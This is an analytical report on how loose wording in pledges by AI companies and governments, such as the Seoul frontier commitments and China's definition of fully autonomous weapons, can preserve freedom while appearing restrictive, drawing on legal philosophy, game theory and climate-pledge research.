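# Strategic vagueness in what AI developers and states promise not to build

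## What a promise not to build is made of

AI companies and governments have publicly promised not to build, release or use certain kinds of AI system. The promises concern weapons that attack without a human decision, models whose dangers nobody can contain, and machines that outdo people at almost everything. Some are a sentence in a blog post, while others are written into company policies, contracts or joint declarations. In this report, *pledge* means any such promise, whatever its form.

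How much a pledge restricts the promiser depends on its wording. A government that renounces "fully autonomous" weapons gives up very little if no weapon it wants counts as fully autonomous. A company that promises to pause before "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine as capable as a person at most mental work) has promised nothing definite until someone defines AGI. Strategic vagueness means using such loose wording to win credit for a promise while keeping the freedom it seems to give up. Lawyers and diplomats encountered this problem long before AI, and most of the tools for analyzing such promises come from them and from philosophers of language.

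### Seven parts

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to safety commitments that the British and South Korean governments announced. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as the text is titled in AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, contains a one-sentence promise not to build. The companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot apply mitigations that keep its risks below certain thresholds.

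The sentence has seven parts, though some of them sit elsewhere in the document:

- **Who promises:** the organisations on the list, and nobody else.
- **The verb:** "develop or deploy", a wide pair. A pledge might instead forbid only research, training, release or use.
- **The object term**, meaning the words that name the forbidden thing: "a model or system". A definition at the end limits this to "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones.
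- **The qualifiers**, words that narrow the pledge: the risks must be "severe", and the thresholds mark the point where such risks become intolerable "unless adequately mitigated".
- **The trigger**, the event or finding that brings a conditional pledge into force: no available mitigation keeps the risk below the threshold.
- **Who judges:** the companies. They go ahead "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds".
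- **How the promise can change or end:** the companies' approaches "may evolve", provided they explain the changes in public. They owe no notice period and need nobody's consent.

The companies also set the thresholds. The UK government, in its press release, expected them to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". So each company sets its own threshold, measures how close it is and decides whether it has crossed it. A clause is *self-judging* if only the promiser decides whether its conditions are met. The strong words "at all" in the Seoul text depend entirely on a self-judging clause.

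Loosening any of the seven parts can free the promiser, even when the other six stay firm. Take an invented pledge by a company not to build a model that can design new pathogens:

| Part | Firm wording | Looser wording | What the company may then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who promises | "We and every firm we control" | "Our research division" | Build the model in another division |
| Verb | "will not train or release" | "will not release" | Train the model and use it in-house |
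| Object term | "a model that scores above 60 on this named test" | "a dangerous biology model" | Argue that this one is not dangerous |
| Qualifier | none | "knowingly" | Train the model and skip the test |
| Trigger | "from today" | "once reliable tests exist" | Carry on while experts dispute the tests |
| Who judges | "a named outside laboratory decides" | "in our judgement" | Clear itself |
| Change or end | "for ten years" | "we may update this policy" | Drop the promise the week before it would bite |

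Sometimes the trigger is itself a judgment by whoever made the promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues against halting AI development, partly because he thinks safe AI is possible. He adds in a parenthesis that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The verb "stop" is very broad, and no adjectives narrow the promise. But the trigger is a change of mind inside the company, which no outsider can observe or prove.

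### Vague, ambiguous, general, precise

People call at least three kinds of loose wording "vague", and each kind has different effects and remedies.

The standard example in legal philosophy is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park, which the British philosopher H.L.A. Hart introduced in 1958. According to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Hart almost certainly took it from a 1931 American case about whether an aeroplane was a vehicle under a statute on stolen vehicles. Hart held that a rule has a core, where it plainly applies (an ordinary car), and a surrounding penumbra, where its application is uncertain.

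A term is *vague* if it has borderline cases that nothing in the text settles. Everyone agrees that a car is a vehicle, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that people disagree with one another, and even contradict themselves, about whether an elevator is one. More information can settle some doubtful cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy who may or may not be obese. His mother can calculate his body mass index, and that may answer the question. In an absolute borderline case, no possible inquiry would help, because the word's meaning leaves the question open. Disputes over whether an AI model is "dangerous" or "autonomous" can be of either kind, and more testing helps only when people disagree because they lack test results.

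Vague terms also have no obvious cutoff. A one-day-old human is a child, and one more day never seems to end childhood, so by small steps a hundred-year-old is a child too. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox. A developer who adds one modest capability at a time can reason the same way about a vague object term, and no single step will obviously break the promise.

*Ambiguity* means that a term has two or more distinct meanings and the text does not show which one applies. If a town has a public garden and a business park, "the park" is ambiguous. An author can resolve ambiguity by stating which meaning was intended, but this does not resolve vagueness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. The speaker has to stipulate a line that the ordinary word does not contain. A rule against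 vehicles in the park, for example, might draw the line at motors above a stated wattage.

A term has *generality* when it covers a large class of things. This is easy to confuse with vagueness, partly because people also call statements "vague" when they are too general. But a broad term need not be vague. "Prime number" covers infinitely many numbers and has no borderline cases. A park rule of "nothing with wheels" excludes lorries, prams and rolling suitcases with little room for argument, while "no bulky lorries" covers far fewer things and invites an argument over each of them. A broad rule also covers things its drafter never thought of. "Nothing with wheels" excludes the electric scooter, which a rule against cars, vans and motorcycles would admit. Calling a pledge sweeping is therefore a different criticism from calling it vague, and a sweeping pledge may well be the one that constrains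 whoever makes it.

*Precision* is the degree to which a text settles what conduct it requires, allows or forbids. More specific nouns help, but they don't settle every case. In reply to Hart's example of a rule banning vehicles from a park, the American legal theorist Lon Fuller imagined some patriots who want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal there as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller argued that nobody could know whether the rule excluded it without asking what the rule was for. Both sides of a dispute over a pledge can appeal to purpose in the same way. The promiser can say that a system covered by the wording "was never the sort of system we had in mind", and a critic can argue that the pledge also applies to a system the wording leaves out.

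A more precise rule is not always stricter. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, borrow an example from Schauer. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour doesn't slow drivers who normally go 50, but a sign that reads "drive slowly" does if they take it to mean ten miles per hour below their usual speed. Drafters can also use precise wording to create exceptions and loopholes. Abbott and colleagues still expect loose wording to favour the promiser in most prohibitions, at least where no outside body has the authority to interpret them.

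### Forms of pledge, and who can enforce them

A *public statement*, such as Amodei's parenthesis, is backed mostly by the speaker's reputation. Customers, employees and journalists can hold the speaker to it, and in some countries the law against misleading consumers or investors may apply if the statement was false when it was made. A *company policy* is more detailed and gives staff something to cite. The company's own management or board normally enforces it and can usually rewrite it too, unless a statute obliges the company to keep to what it has published. A *contract* is stronger because the other party can go to court or walk away. Outsiders usually can do neither, even if the promise was meant to protect them, and the two parties can agree to amend it in private.

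In a *political declaration*, governments or companies make a joint promise without creating legal duties. A recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, though it is more about controls on AI than about things not to build. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page text, which calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as an instruction to the companies to police themselves, and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) noted that the accord creates no legally binding rules. If a signatory ignores it, the others can complain and the government can pursue legislation, but nobody can sue on the accord itself.

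A *statute* is enforced by regulators, prosecutors and courts, and a company cannot repeal it. A *treaty* binds states, but its enforcement is patchy. Abbott and colleagues explain that under general international law, only a state injured by the breach may bring a complaint, through diplomacy or any dispute procedure the parties have accepted. That state can seek reparation and, if that fails, take proportionate countermeasures.

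Most arms control treaties also let parties withdraw, under a clause repeated from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. A party may leave if it "decides that extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. Each party judges for itself whether this condition is met, much as under the Seoul commitments. The drafters included the clause as a restraint, because the alternative was an unconditional right to leave. The European Convention on Human Rights also lets states depart from some duties in an emergency, but a court reviews whether the conditions hold.

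### Obligation, precision and delegation

Legal form is thus a poor guide to how firmly a text constrains anyone. Abbott and colleagues rate rules on three scales instead of asking only whether they are law. *Obligation* is how far the rule legally binds the parties. *Precision* is how clearly it defines the conduct at issue. *Delegation* is how much authority the parties have given others, such as courts or inspectors, to interpret and apply it. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. Rating each as high or low gives eight combinations. World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property are high on all three. The 1963 test ban is binding and quite precise, but its parties delegated almost nothing. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise, delegated little, and was expressly non-binding.

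The Seoul pledge ranks near the bottom on obligation because the companies describe their commitments as voluntary. It is also low on delegation, since the companies promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing risks, and a company could keep that promise by saying that none do.

Precision is harder to rate. The text uses "as appropriate" four times, and much of the promise depends on the words "severe" and "adequately". But the signatories accept that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", and they agree to give specific examples of intolerable risk. The joint text leaves each company to supply the precision in its own *safety framework*, the published policy that sets out which model capabilities require which safeguards, and when the company would stop. The Seoul text by itself is most fairly rated low on all three. A company that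 publishes a sharp threshold makes its own version more precise but doesn't raise its rating on the other two.

The scales also show that vagueness matters most when there is no court to interpret the promise. American antitrust law forbids "conspiracies in restraint of trade", a very loose prohibition, yet judges have built a detailed body of rules on it. When a strong court interprets an imprecise rule, discretion shifts to the court. Without a court, as Abbott and colleagues observe, the interpreters are usually the actors whose conduct the rule is meant to govern. Promisers sometimes ask for precision themselves, perhaps because they worry about a court's discretion, which isn't a concern when they will be their own judge. During the 1998 negotiations on an international criminal court, the United States pressed for "clear, precise, and specific definitions" of each offence because it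 wanted to leave the judges little room.

### Hedged and substantive pledges

None of the three scales measures how much a pledge demands. Abbott and colleagues deliberately treat that question separately, because a non-binding declaration and a binding treaty can have identical content. A pledge is *hedged* if its wording leaves the promiser free to do most of what it would otherwise do, and *substantive* if it rules out something the promiser could do and has reason to want. Some pledges are neither. For example, a landlocked country that renounced aircraft carriers in a treaty without loopholes would give up nothing.

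Loose wording does not prove an intent to evade. Abbott and colleagues argue that imprecision in treaties is generally deliberate and seldom the result of bad drafting, but the reasons for it vary. The drafters of the European Economic Community's competition rules banned price-fixing by name, then added a broad standard because they could not foresee every other abuse. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer was mostly general exhortation, and the far more exact Montreal Protocol followed two years later. But according to the US State Department's manual, very general undertakings without performance criteria are often a sign that the parties did not intend to be legally bound. Even that does not show that they intended to do what they promised not to do.

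A developer can also do more than it promises. Amodei's promise to stop has about the loosest trigger possible, yet the same essay announced a delay that gave competitors time to gain ground. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anyone who judged the company by the promise alone would have missed this. The delay does not make the promise any firmer, though, since a company that delays voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses.

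## Why a promiser leaves a term undefined

Amodei gave a length for Anthropic's delay but no figure for the promise to stop altogether. People sometimes leave the important word undefined because they are hiding something. They also do it because they are bargaining with someone who disagrees, because they don't know what the technology will look like, or because a good definition seems to take more work than it is worth. Each motive should leave different evidence, so an observer can sometimes tell which one applies.

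### Rival explanations and what they predict

The suspicious explanation is that the promiser wants credit for the promise now but also wants to stay free to build the system later. A company that can't tell whether it will want a certain system in three years gives up much less by renouncing it under a name it can later say doesn't apply than by renouncing it in exact terms. If that is the motive, the promiser would be vague about systems it plans to build or may soon plan to build. It would be exact where exactness protects it, for instance in the terms it sets for its own customers. It would also decline someone else's workable definition, and keep declining after the technology has become familiar.

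States may also want to keep rivals guessing. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström 2008) models a big power that may attack a small one. The small power starts without advanced weapons, can invest in trying to get them, and can turn inspectors away. Some possible leaders of the big power would attack only if they believed the small one was unarmed, so the small power has a strong reason to arm when inspections always reveal the truth. When outsiders can't be sure whether it has the weapons, the doubt protects it even if it is unarmed, and it has less reason to arm. Under some conditions both countries are better off with the doubt, though the big power will sometimes attack a country that turns out to have the weapons. One of the paper's examples is Saddam Hussein, who told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to dispel the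 doubt abroad because he thought the truth would embolden his enemies.

That model is about uncertainty over what a country owns, not over what its words mean. But a state that renounces a weapon without defining it creates much the same uncertainty, because its rivals can't tell from the promise which systems it lacks.

Joint texts bring in a different motive, because parties who can't agree on a definition may still prefer a text without one to no text at all. If so, the vague terms should be the ones the negotiators disagreed about, early drafts should be more precise than the final version, and the parties should be more definite when each speaks for itself. The Seoul commitments, which left each signatory to write its own thresholds, seem partly to fit this pattern.

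A promiser may also be honestly unsure how to define a term. A developer asked in 2026 to define a dangerous system of 2031, for example, may not know what to write. Lipman (2025), in *Why is Language Vague?*, points to ordinary contracts, which often require a party to act "with all due speed" or to take "appropriate care". People who fear circumstances they can't yet imagine avoid exact terms so as not to trap themselves, and hope the right reading will be clear when the time comes. A promiser in this position should be able to say what it is unsure about and give clear examples on both sides of the line. It should also sharpen the term as real systems arrive, and sometimes accept a reading that goes against its interests. An observer can tell only from later conduct whether a promiser is unsure or is keeping its options open, because it might say "we don't want to trap ourselves" in either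 case.

The most mundane reason to leave a term undefined is cost. Lawyers' time is expensive, and it makes little sense to spend weeks on a case that will probably never come up. In *Constructive Ambiguity*, a study of intellectual property licences, Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai (2015) find ambiguity most useful in contracts that run for a long time, depend on a continuing relationship, and cover complex or uncertain matters. Many AI pledges have at least two of those features. But they also distinguish the core of a deal from its periphery, based on how probable an issue is, how much it matters and when it is likely to arise, and they think ambiguity is often efficient at the periphery but generally unwarranted at the core.

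In a promise not to build something, the term for that thing is about as central as a term can be. The effort of drafting might excuse leaving "promptly" undefined in a reporting clause, but it is a poor excuse for leaving this term undefined. That excuse should also disappear when someone else offers to do the drafting. A promiser who was only short of time will accept a decent definition from a standards body or a university. One who rejects it either thinks the definition will become outdated, and can explain how, or didn't want a definition.

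Sixteen signatories to the same sentence may leave a term undefined for different reasons. One may want flexibility, another may want a deal before the summit closes, and a third may not have thought much about the definition.

### How much an observer can believe

What a promiser says also depends on what listeners will believe. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of what economists call cheap talk. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and the receiver acts on what the sender says in a way that affects them both. In the simplest version, the sender gives up nothing by talking, and nobody can check what the sender says. A public pledge with no inspector comes close to this.

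Suppose a company's true restraint, *r*, lies between 0 and 1. At 0 it would build anything, and at 1 it would give up every system that looked dangerous. Observers don't know *r* and think every value equally likely. They choose a level of trust and want it to match *r*, while the company wants their trust to be 0.1 higher than *r*. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual trust and the level it wants.

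Exact claims quickly fail because companies inflate them. If observers took announcements at face value, a company at 0.4 would announce 0.5, and every other company would also add a tenth. Observers who understood this would subtract a tenth, companies would then add two tenths, and observers would soon learn nothing from the numbers.

A cruder language can survive. Let there be two messages, "low" and "high", with a dividing line at *x*. Observers who hear "low" know only that *r* lies between 0 and *x*, so their best choice is the middle of that range, *x*/2. If they hear "high", they choose (1 + *x*)/2. A company exactly on the line must be indifferent between the two messages, because otherwise companies just to one side of it would switch. That company wants trust of *x* + 0.1, so this level has to lie halfway between the two responses:

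*x* + 0.1 = ½ [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2] = (1 + 2*x*)/4

4*x* + 0.4 = 1 + 2*x*

*x* = 0.3

Observers therefore give trust of 0.15 to a company that says "low" and 0.65 to one that says "high". Nobody gains by lying. A company at 0.25 wants trust of 0.35, so it says "low", which falls 0.20 short, because "high" would overshoot by 0.30. A company at 0.35 wants 0.45 and says "high", since that misses by 0.20 and "low" would miss by 0.30.

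There is no room for a third message. The same condition holds at every dividing line, so each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the gap between what the two sides want, which here is 0.4. Three ranges would have lengths of *w*, *w* + 0.4 and *w* + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 whatever *w* is. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes, derives the general limit: with a gap of *b*, observers can believe *N* different messages only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. A gap of 0.05 allows three messages and a gap of 0.01 allows seven. At 0.25 or more, observers learn nothing from what the company says. However small the gap, observers may always ignore the talk, in which case the company has no reason to make it informative. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that such divisions exist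 and repaired it, so the theorem still holds.

The uneven split is consistent with how pledges look. Seven in ten companies, from the fairly careless at 0.31 to the scrupulous at 0.99, make the same favorable statement, "high." An observer can use it to rule out the worst companies but can't rank the rest.

The company loses by this too. Averaged over all values of *r*, observers' squared error is about 0.083 with no communication and 0.031 with the two messages. The company's average loss with the two messages is 0.041, which would fall to 0.010 if it could tell the exact truth and be believed. In a related result that holds under somewhat wider conditions, Sobel and Crawford prove that before the sender learns its private information, both sides prefer the outcome with the most believable messages. On this account, a company that doesn't yet know how tempted it will be should welcome an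 outside auditor, but one that already knows may not. In the example, a company with *r* between 0.45 and 0.65 does better by saying "high" than it would if observers knew the exact figure, and so does a company below 0.15 that says "low".

The model depends heavily on the assumption that the company dislikes getting far too much trust, perhaps because people who overestimate it will ask for things it can't deliver. A company that wanted as much trust as possible, whatever its real restraint, would always send the most flattering message, and observers would learn nothing from it. It is hard to say how closely any real developer resembles the company in the model.

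### Coarse statements and vague words

The cheap-talk model explains why a promiser makes coarse statements, but not why it makes vague ones. "High" has a sharp boundary in the example, at 0.3, and everyone who understands the game knows where it is. Lipman points out that this holds for the whole family of models, because a message used in a definite set of cases and in no others has a precise meaning, however little information it conveys. De Jaegher and van Rooij, in *Strategic Vagueness, and appropriate contexts*, accordingly treat Sobel and Crawford's result as "strategic generality". A developer who says "we will not build the most dangerous systems", and has a private list of them, is being general. If there is no list, and the developer itself couldn't say whether some systems count, the statement is vague.

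Lipman goes further and shows that when speaker and listener want the same thing, some precise language always does at least as well as any vague one. For example, suppose you have only two words to describe someone to a colleague who will meet him at the airport. The best plan is to use one word if he is shorter than the median person and the other if he is taller, so that your colleague tries the shortest or the tallest person waiting. The line between the two words should be sharp. Lipman doesn't claim to know why language is vague, and the full abstract of his paper is "I don't know." He thinks the models are missing something, rather than that people have been using language badly for thousands of years.

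*Explaining vague language* (Égré and Spector, 2024) compares this result with a Bayesian account in which vague words can be strictly more informative than precise ones. If your best guess is that a crowd numbers 100, and 80 or 120 would surprise you, "around 100" conveys that numbers near 100 are more likely than numbers near 80 or 120, while "between 80 and 120" does not. Lipman replies that a speaker could in principle state the probabilities outright, which would be at least as good, so the argument works only if stating them is harder. That is plainly true for most people, but it is a weaker excuse for a developer with a forecasting team, which can publish a percentage if it has estimated one.

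When two parties' interests conflict, vagueness can sometimes make honest communication possible. De Jaegher and van Rooij use a story about Juliet, who either loves Romeo or is merely fond of him, and in both cases would like him to act as if she loved him. He therefore has good reason to doubt a plain "I love you". Now suppose her messages sometimes get lost, declarations of love most often. When a message is lost, Romeo hedges, which is the response she likes least. A Juliet who is merely fond of him then no longer gains by exaggerating, so he can believe the messages that do arrive. This works only if she can't control how he receives them. De Jaegher and van Rooij admit that the model is very difficult to connect with natural language. It also fits pledges poorly, because their makers can publish a clarification whenever a reading doesn't suit them.

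### A sharp limit and a blurred one

More practically, a vague term means that observers will disagree about whether the promiser has broken its word. This disagreement can loosen a promise or tighten it, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a company has promised not to build systems above a certain level of capability. If everyone thinks it has broken the promise, it loses 20 units of value, counting both money and reputation. If only some observers think so, it loses a proportional share of the 20. The promise could set the limit at exactly 100 on an agreed scale, or it could rule out anything "excessively capable", which people understand to mean somewhere around 100. The company is considering two systems, one at 105 that would be worth 10 units and one at 95 that would be worth 5.

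| | System at 105, worth 10 | System at 95, worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Sharp limit at 100** | | |
| Observers who see a breach | 100% | 0% |
| Expected cost | 20 | 0 |
| Decision | Don't build | Build, gain 5 |
| **"Excessively capable"** | | |
| Observers who see a breach | 40% | 30% |
| Expected cost | 8 | 6 |
| Decision | Build, gain 2 | Don't build |

So under the vague wording, the company can build a system that the sharp limit would have ruled out, but it can't build one that the sharp limit would have allowed. It ends up worse off, with 2 instead of 5. That result depends entirely on which systems the company has in mind. If it had three projects at 105 and none at 95, it would much prefer the vague promise.

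*Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen* (Lang, 2016) finds the same two-way effect in a model of firms that don't know exactly where the threshold of legality lies. The uncertainty raises the chance of conviction for firms below the threshold and lowers it for those above, which improves welfare in the model.

Firms often dislike vague rules. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, observe that large, well-advised corporations lobby agencies to clarify vague standards, and will accept less favourable rules if they are clear. In a 2017 summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they conclude that more uncertainty harms firms when enforcement is targeted, meaning that it becomes more likely the further a firm departs from the law. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, likewise finds that lower uncertainty tends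 to produce both more compliant positions and greater private gains. These findings count against the idea that a promiser always gains from loose wording. But these firms face regulators who can punish them, whereas a company that has published a voluntary pledge usually does not.

In the invented example, that difference comes from assuming that the harm to the company rises in proportion to the share of observers who object. Suppose instead that the company suffers only if more than half of them agree that it broke its word. Then neither 40% nor 30% is enough to hurt it, so it builds both systems, and the vagueness has only loosened the promise. With voluntary pledges, I suspect that an accusation tends to fade if most informed people dispute it.

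The company can also lower the percentages. If publishing its own reading of "excessively capable" a year ahead cuts the 40% to 20%, the company loses only 4 on the system at 105.

If a promiser cares more about its reputation, so that its loss from an undisputed breach is 50 instead of 20, its expected loss from building the system at 105 is 20, twice what the system is worth. The vague promise now deters it from building either system. Whether vague wording makes a promiser bolder or more cautious therefore depends a good deal on how much it minds being seen to break its promise.

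### What climate pledges show

Governments have made enough climate pledges to test this. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each state writes its own pledge to cut emissions, with few rules about its contents. In the first round, 32 pledges set an absolute target and 78 promised cuts relative to business-as-usual projections. Nine set a target relative to something like economic output, and 35 only listed policies and actions. *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges* (Tørstad and Wiborg, 2023) examines whether the less precise pledges promised more or less than the others. "Ambiguity" there means missing, conditional or hard-to-interpret information, which is closer to low precision than to double meaning.

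In one model, a government's promise can be vague for two reasons. *Structural uncertainty* is vagueness the government can't avoid, because it lacks the statistics, staff or money to know how far it could cut. *Strategic ambiguity* is vagueness it adds on purpose. The government first chooses how much to promise, given what it doesn't know, and then decides how much ambiguity to add. For example, a government that thinks it can manage a 10 percent cut might promise "10–20 percent depending on international financial support".

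The first step depends on what Tørstad and Wiborg call compliance concern, which is how much more a government minds missing its target than beating it by the same amount. In an invented example, a country expects to cut emissions by 20 percent, but the result could fall anywhere between 10 and 30. Its losses grow with the square of the gap between pledge and result, and it weighs a shortfall four times as heavily as a surplus. Its best pledge is about 16.7 percent. If better statistics narrow the range to between 15 and 25, the best pledge rises to about 18.3. Tørstad and Wiborg call this lowering of pledges under uncertainty "prudence". A government that cared less about missing the target than about looking ambitious would instead promise more as its uncertainty grew.

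If governments used vague language mostly to look ambitious, their vaguer pledges should contain bigger promises, whereas if they were mostly being careful, those pledges should contain smaller ones.

Tørstad and Wiborg coded 20 features of each pledge, such as which gases it covers and whether it depends on foreign aid, and combined them into an index in three ways. They measured ambition with an existing estimate of how much the world would warm if every country matched that pledge. These estimates range from 1.2°C to more than 5.1°C. Syria, Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia had some of the least precise pledges, while those of Norway, Canada, Japan and the EU countries were highly precise. The main regressions cover 148 states and control for income, fossil fuel revenue, vulnerability to climate change and form of government.

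The vaguer pledges were slightly less ambitious. This held for all three versions of the index, but the result was statistically significant only for the simplest one, and it lost significance when a statistical procedure chose the control variables. The link between vagueness and lower ambition was much clearer in more democratic states, and the difference between democracies and autocracies was significant on all three indices. In the least democratic states, vaguer pledges were if anything a little more ambitious. The version that Tørstad and Wiborg (2024) published in *The Review of International Organizations* also reports the prudence effect mainly among democracies.

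They attribute the difference to voters, courts and journalists, who can punish a democratic government for breaking a promise. To test whether voters care about broken promises, they asked 766 people in five democracies to choose between hypothetical climate agreements. Raising the chance that an agreement would meet its target from 20 to 50 percent made people 25 percentage points more likely to choose it. Doubling the promised emissions cut from 20 to 40 percent added only 6 points.

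Tørstad and Wiborg acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the vagueness in any pledge is structural and how much is strategic, that some factor they left out may bias the estimates, and that they measured states' promises rather than their actions. A pledge might also be both weak and unclear because a government with no interest in cutting emissions put no effort into writing it. Controlling for fossil fuel revenue removes some of that worry, though probably not all.

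The finding also applies only partly to promises not to build. A climate ministry may not know whether its country can cut emissions by a fifth, but a company generally knows whether it can refrain from training a model. The company may be unsure what it will lose by refraining, or which future systems the words will cover, but the main source of honest doubt in the climate case is largely absent. Tørstad and Wiborg expect deliberate ambiguity to play a larger part in fields where states know more about what they can deliver.

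### Constructive ambiguity

Diplomats use a more favourable term, *constructive ambiguity*, for unclear wording that all parties knowingly accept in order to reach agreement. D'Amato (2010) writes in *Purposeful Ambiguity as International Legal Strategy* that international law is full of deliberate ambiguities, and takes the status of Taiwan as the main example. The United States has acknowledged Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China without endorsing it. This allowed Washington to open full diplomatic relations with Beijing in 1979 and pass a law that same year to continue dealing with Taiwan. If pressed for a clear answer, Washington would probably have lost one of the two relationships.

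Parties may leave a term undefined because an agreement is often worth having before they can agree on everything. Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai argue that ambiguity can close deals that would otherwise fail, preserve trust between the parties, and let a contract adapt to unforeseen events. Many countries joined the Paris Agreement partly because its requirements were loose. Parties can also build on a loose text later, as they did when they followed the 1985 ozone convention with the Montreal Protocol. Demanding exact terms in 1985 might have prevented both the convention and the protocol.

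Critics answer that leaving a term undefined only postpones the dispute. The parties still disagree, and each now has a signed text to quote. The formula on Taiwan did not settle who was right, and in 1996 there was a military show of force in the strait. On climate, Tørstad and Wiborg warn that the flexibility that attracted states also left pledges that others may be unable to verify. A state has less reason to do its share if it can't tell whether others are doing theirs.

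Postponing a dispute can still be sensible if the parties will be better placed to settle it later, for instance because they will know more, trust each other more, or have a court or committee with the authority to choose a reading. With a promise not to build, however, delay often makes the dispute harder to settle. While the term stays open, somebody may build a system near the line. That builder will have spent money and will have a product or weapon to defend, so it will want a definition that excludes its system. Although an ambiguity about how often to hold meetings can wait for years, the parties can't safely leave the forbidden object undefined once someone is able to build it.

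The defence also requires that the parties knew what they were accepting. Negotiators who leave "autonomous" undefined know they have done so, and each can allow for it when deciding how far to rely on the others. The public, which reads only that governments or companies have agreed not to build something, may not realise that the signatories never settled what it was. A company that publishes a pledge on its own can't say it needed vague wording to reach a deal, because there was no disagreement to resolve and no other party to consent to the wording. It may have been unsure, in a hurry, or keeping its options open.

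## "Fully autonomous" weapons in the positions of states

China has told other governments that it supports a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, and its armed forces are developing drone swarms that would need no pilot. It could field many such drones without contradicting its position, because the weapons it proposes to ban are a much smaller class than "fully autonomous" suggests. Other governments define autonomous weapons differently, and their definitions tend to be narrower when they determine what a ban would cover than when they have few consequences.

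Most of this argument has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, such as one on blinding lasers. Its 128 member states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, lately in a Group of Governmental Experts open to all of them. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

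### China's five traits

In April 2018 China gave the expert group a paper that described lethal autonomous weapons by five traits. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) lists them. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. It describes the unacceptable ones by nearly the same five traits.

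Suppose an army buys a loitering munition, a drone that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds a target. The operator marks a square on the map, ten kilometres on each side, and launches the drone. It searches for radar signals, chooses a radar and dives on it, unless the operator aborts the attack first.

| Trait | What the 2022 paper means by it | Does the munition have it? |
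|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive to kill, and the means to deliver it | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the whole task | Arguable, since the operator can intervene but need not |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No, it has an abort button |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims whatever the conditions, scenarios or targets | No, it attacks only radars |
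| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expected | No, its software doesn't change in flight |

The munition clearly has one trait and may have a second. Without its abort button and radio link, it would have three. To have four, it would also have to attack indiscriminately, and to have five, it would have to learn new ways of attacking on its own. Each of the last two changes would make the weapon less useful to its buyer. An army might accept a drone it can't recall, since it can't recall an artillery shell either, but it has little use for one that may attack its own side. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks.

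The hypothetical munition is realistic. In the 1990s China bought the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for radars and dives on them without human approval. The Harpy is selective in its targets and doesn't learn, so a ban on weapons with all five traits would not cover it.

Kania pointed out that a ban of this kind could implicitly legitimise autonomous weapons without the listed traits, such as a discriminating weapon or one with a failsafe for malfunctions. She also thought China's military was unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons, because its command culture values central control and is wary of giving much freedom even to its own officers. If she is right, China would probably keep a promise not to use weapons with all five traits, but the promise would not change its behaviour.

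### One trait or all five

The 2022 paper seems to leave the list open, since it says that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons "should include but not limited to" the five. This could mean that other features can also make a weapon unacceptable, which would widen the ban, or that a weapon must have a sixth trait as well as the five, which would narrow it further.

The paper's next paragraph proposes a legal prohibition for systems "with all of the five characteristics". If any one trait were enough, a rifle would be unacceptable because it is lethal. A ban on any lethal weapon with at least one of the other four traits would make sense, and would cover the munition without its abort button, but the paper doesn't propose that. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), an article by Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, also reads the paper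 as requiring all five traits, and finds that China kept to that threshold through the expert group's sessions in 2025.

That is the better reading of what China would ban, but it doesn't mean China accepts everything else. Strictly, the paragraph makes having all five traits sufficient for prohibition, without saying that it is necessary. The paper also requires that acceptable weapons always be under human control, that people be able to suspend them at any time, and that the weapons comply with the laws of war.

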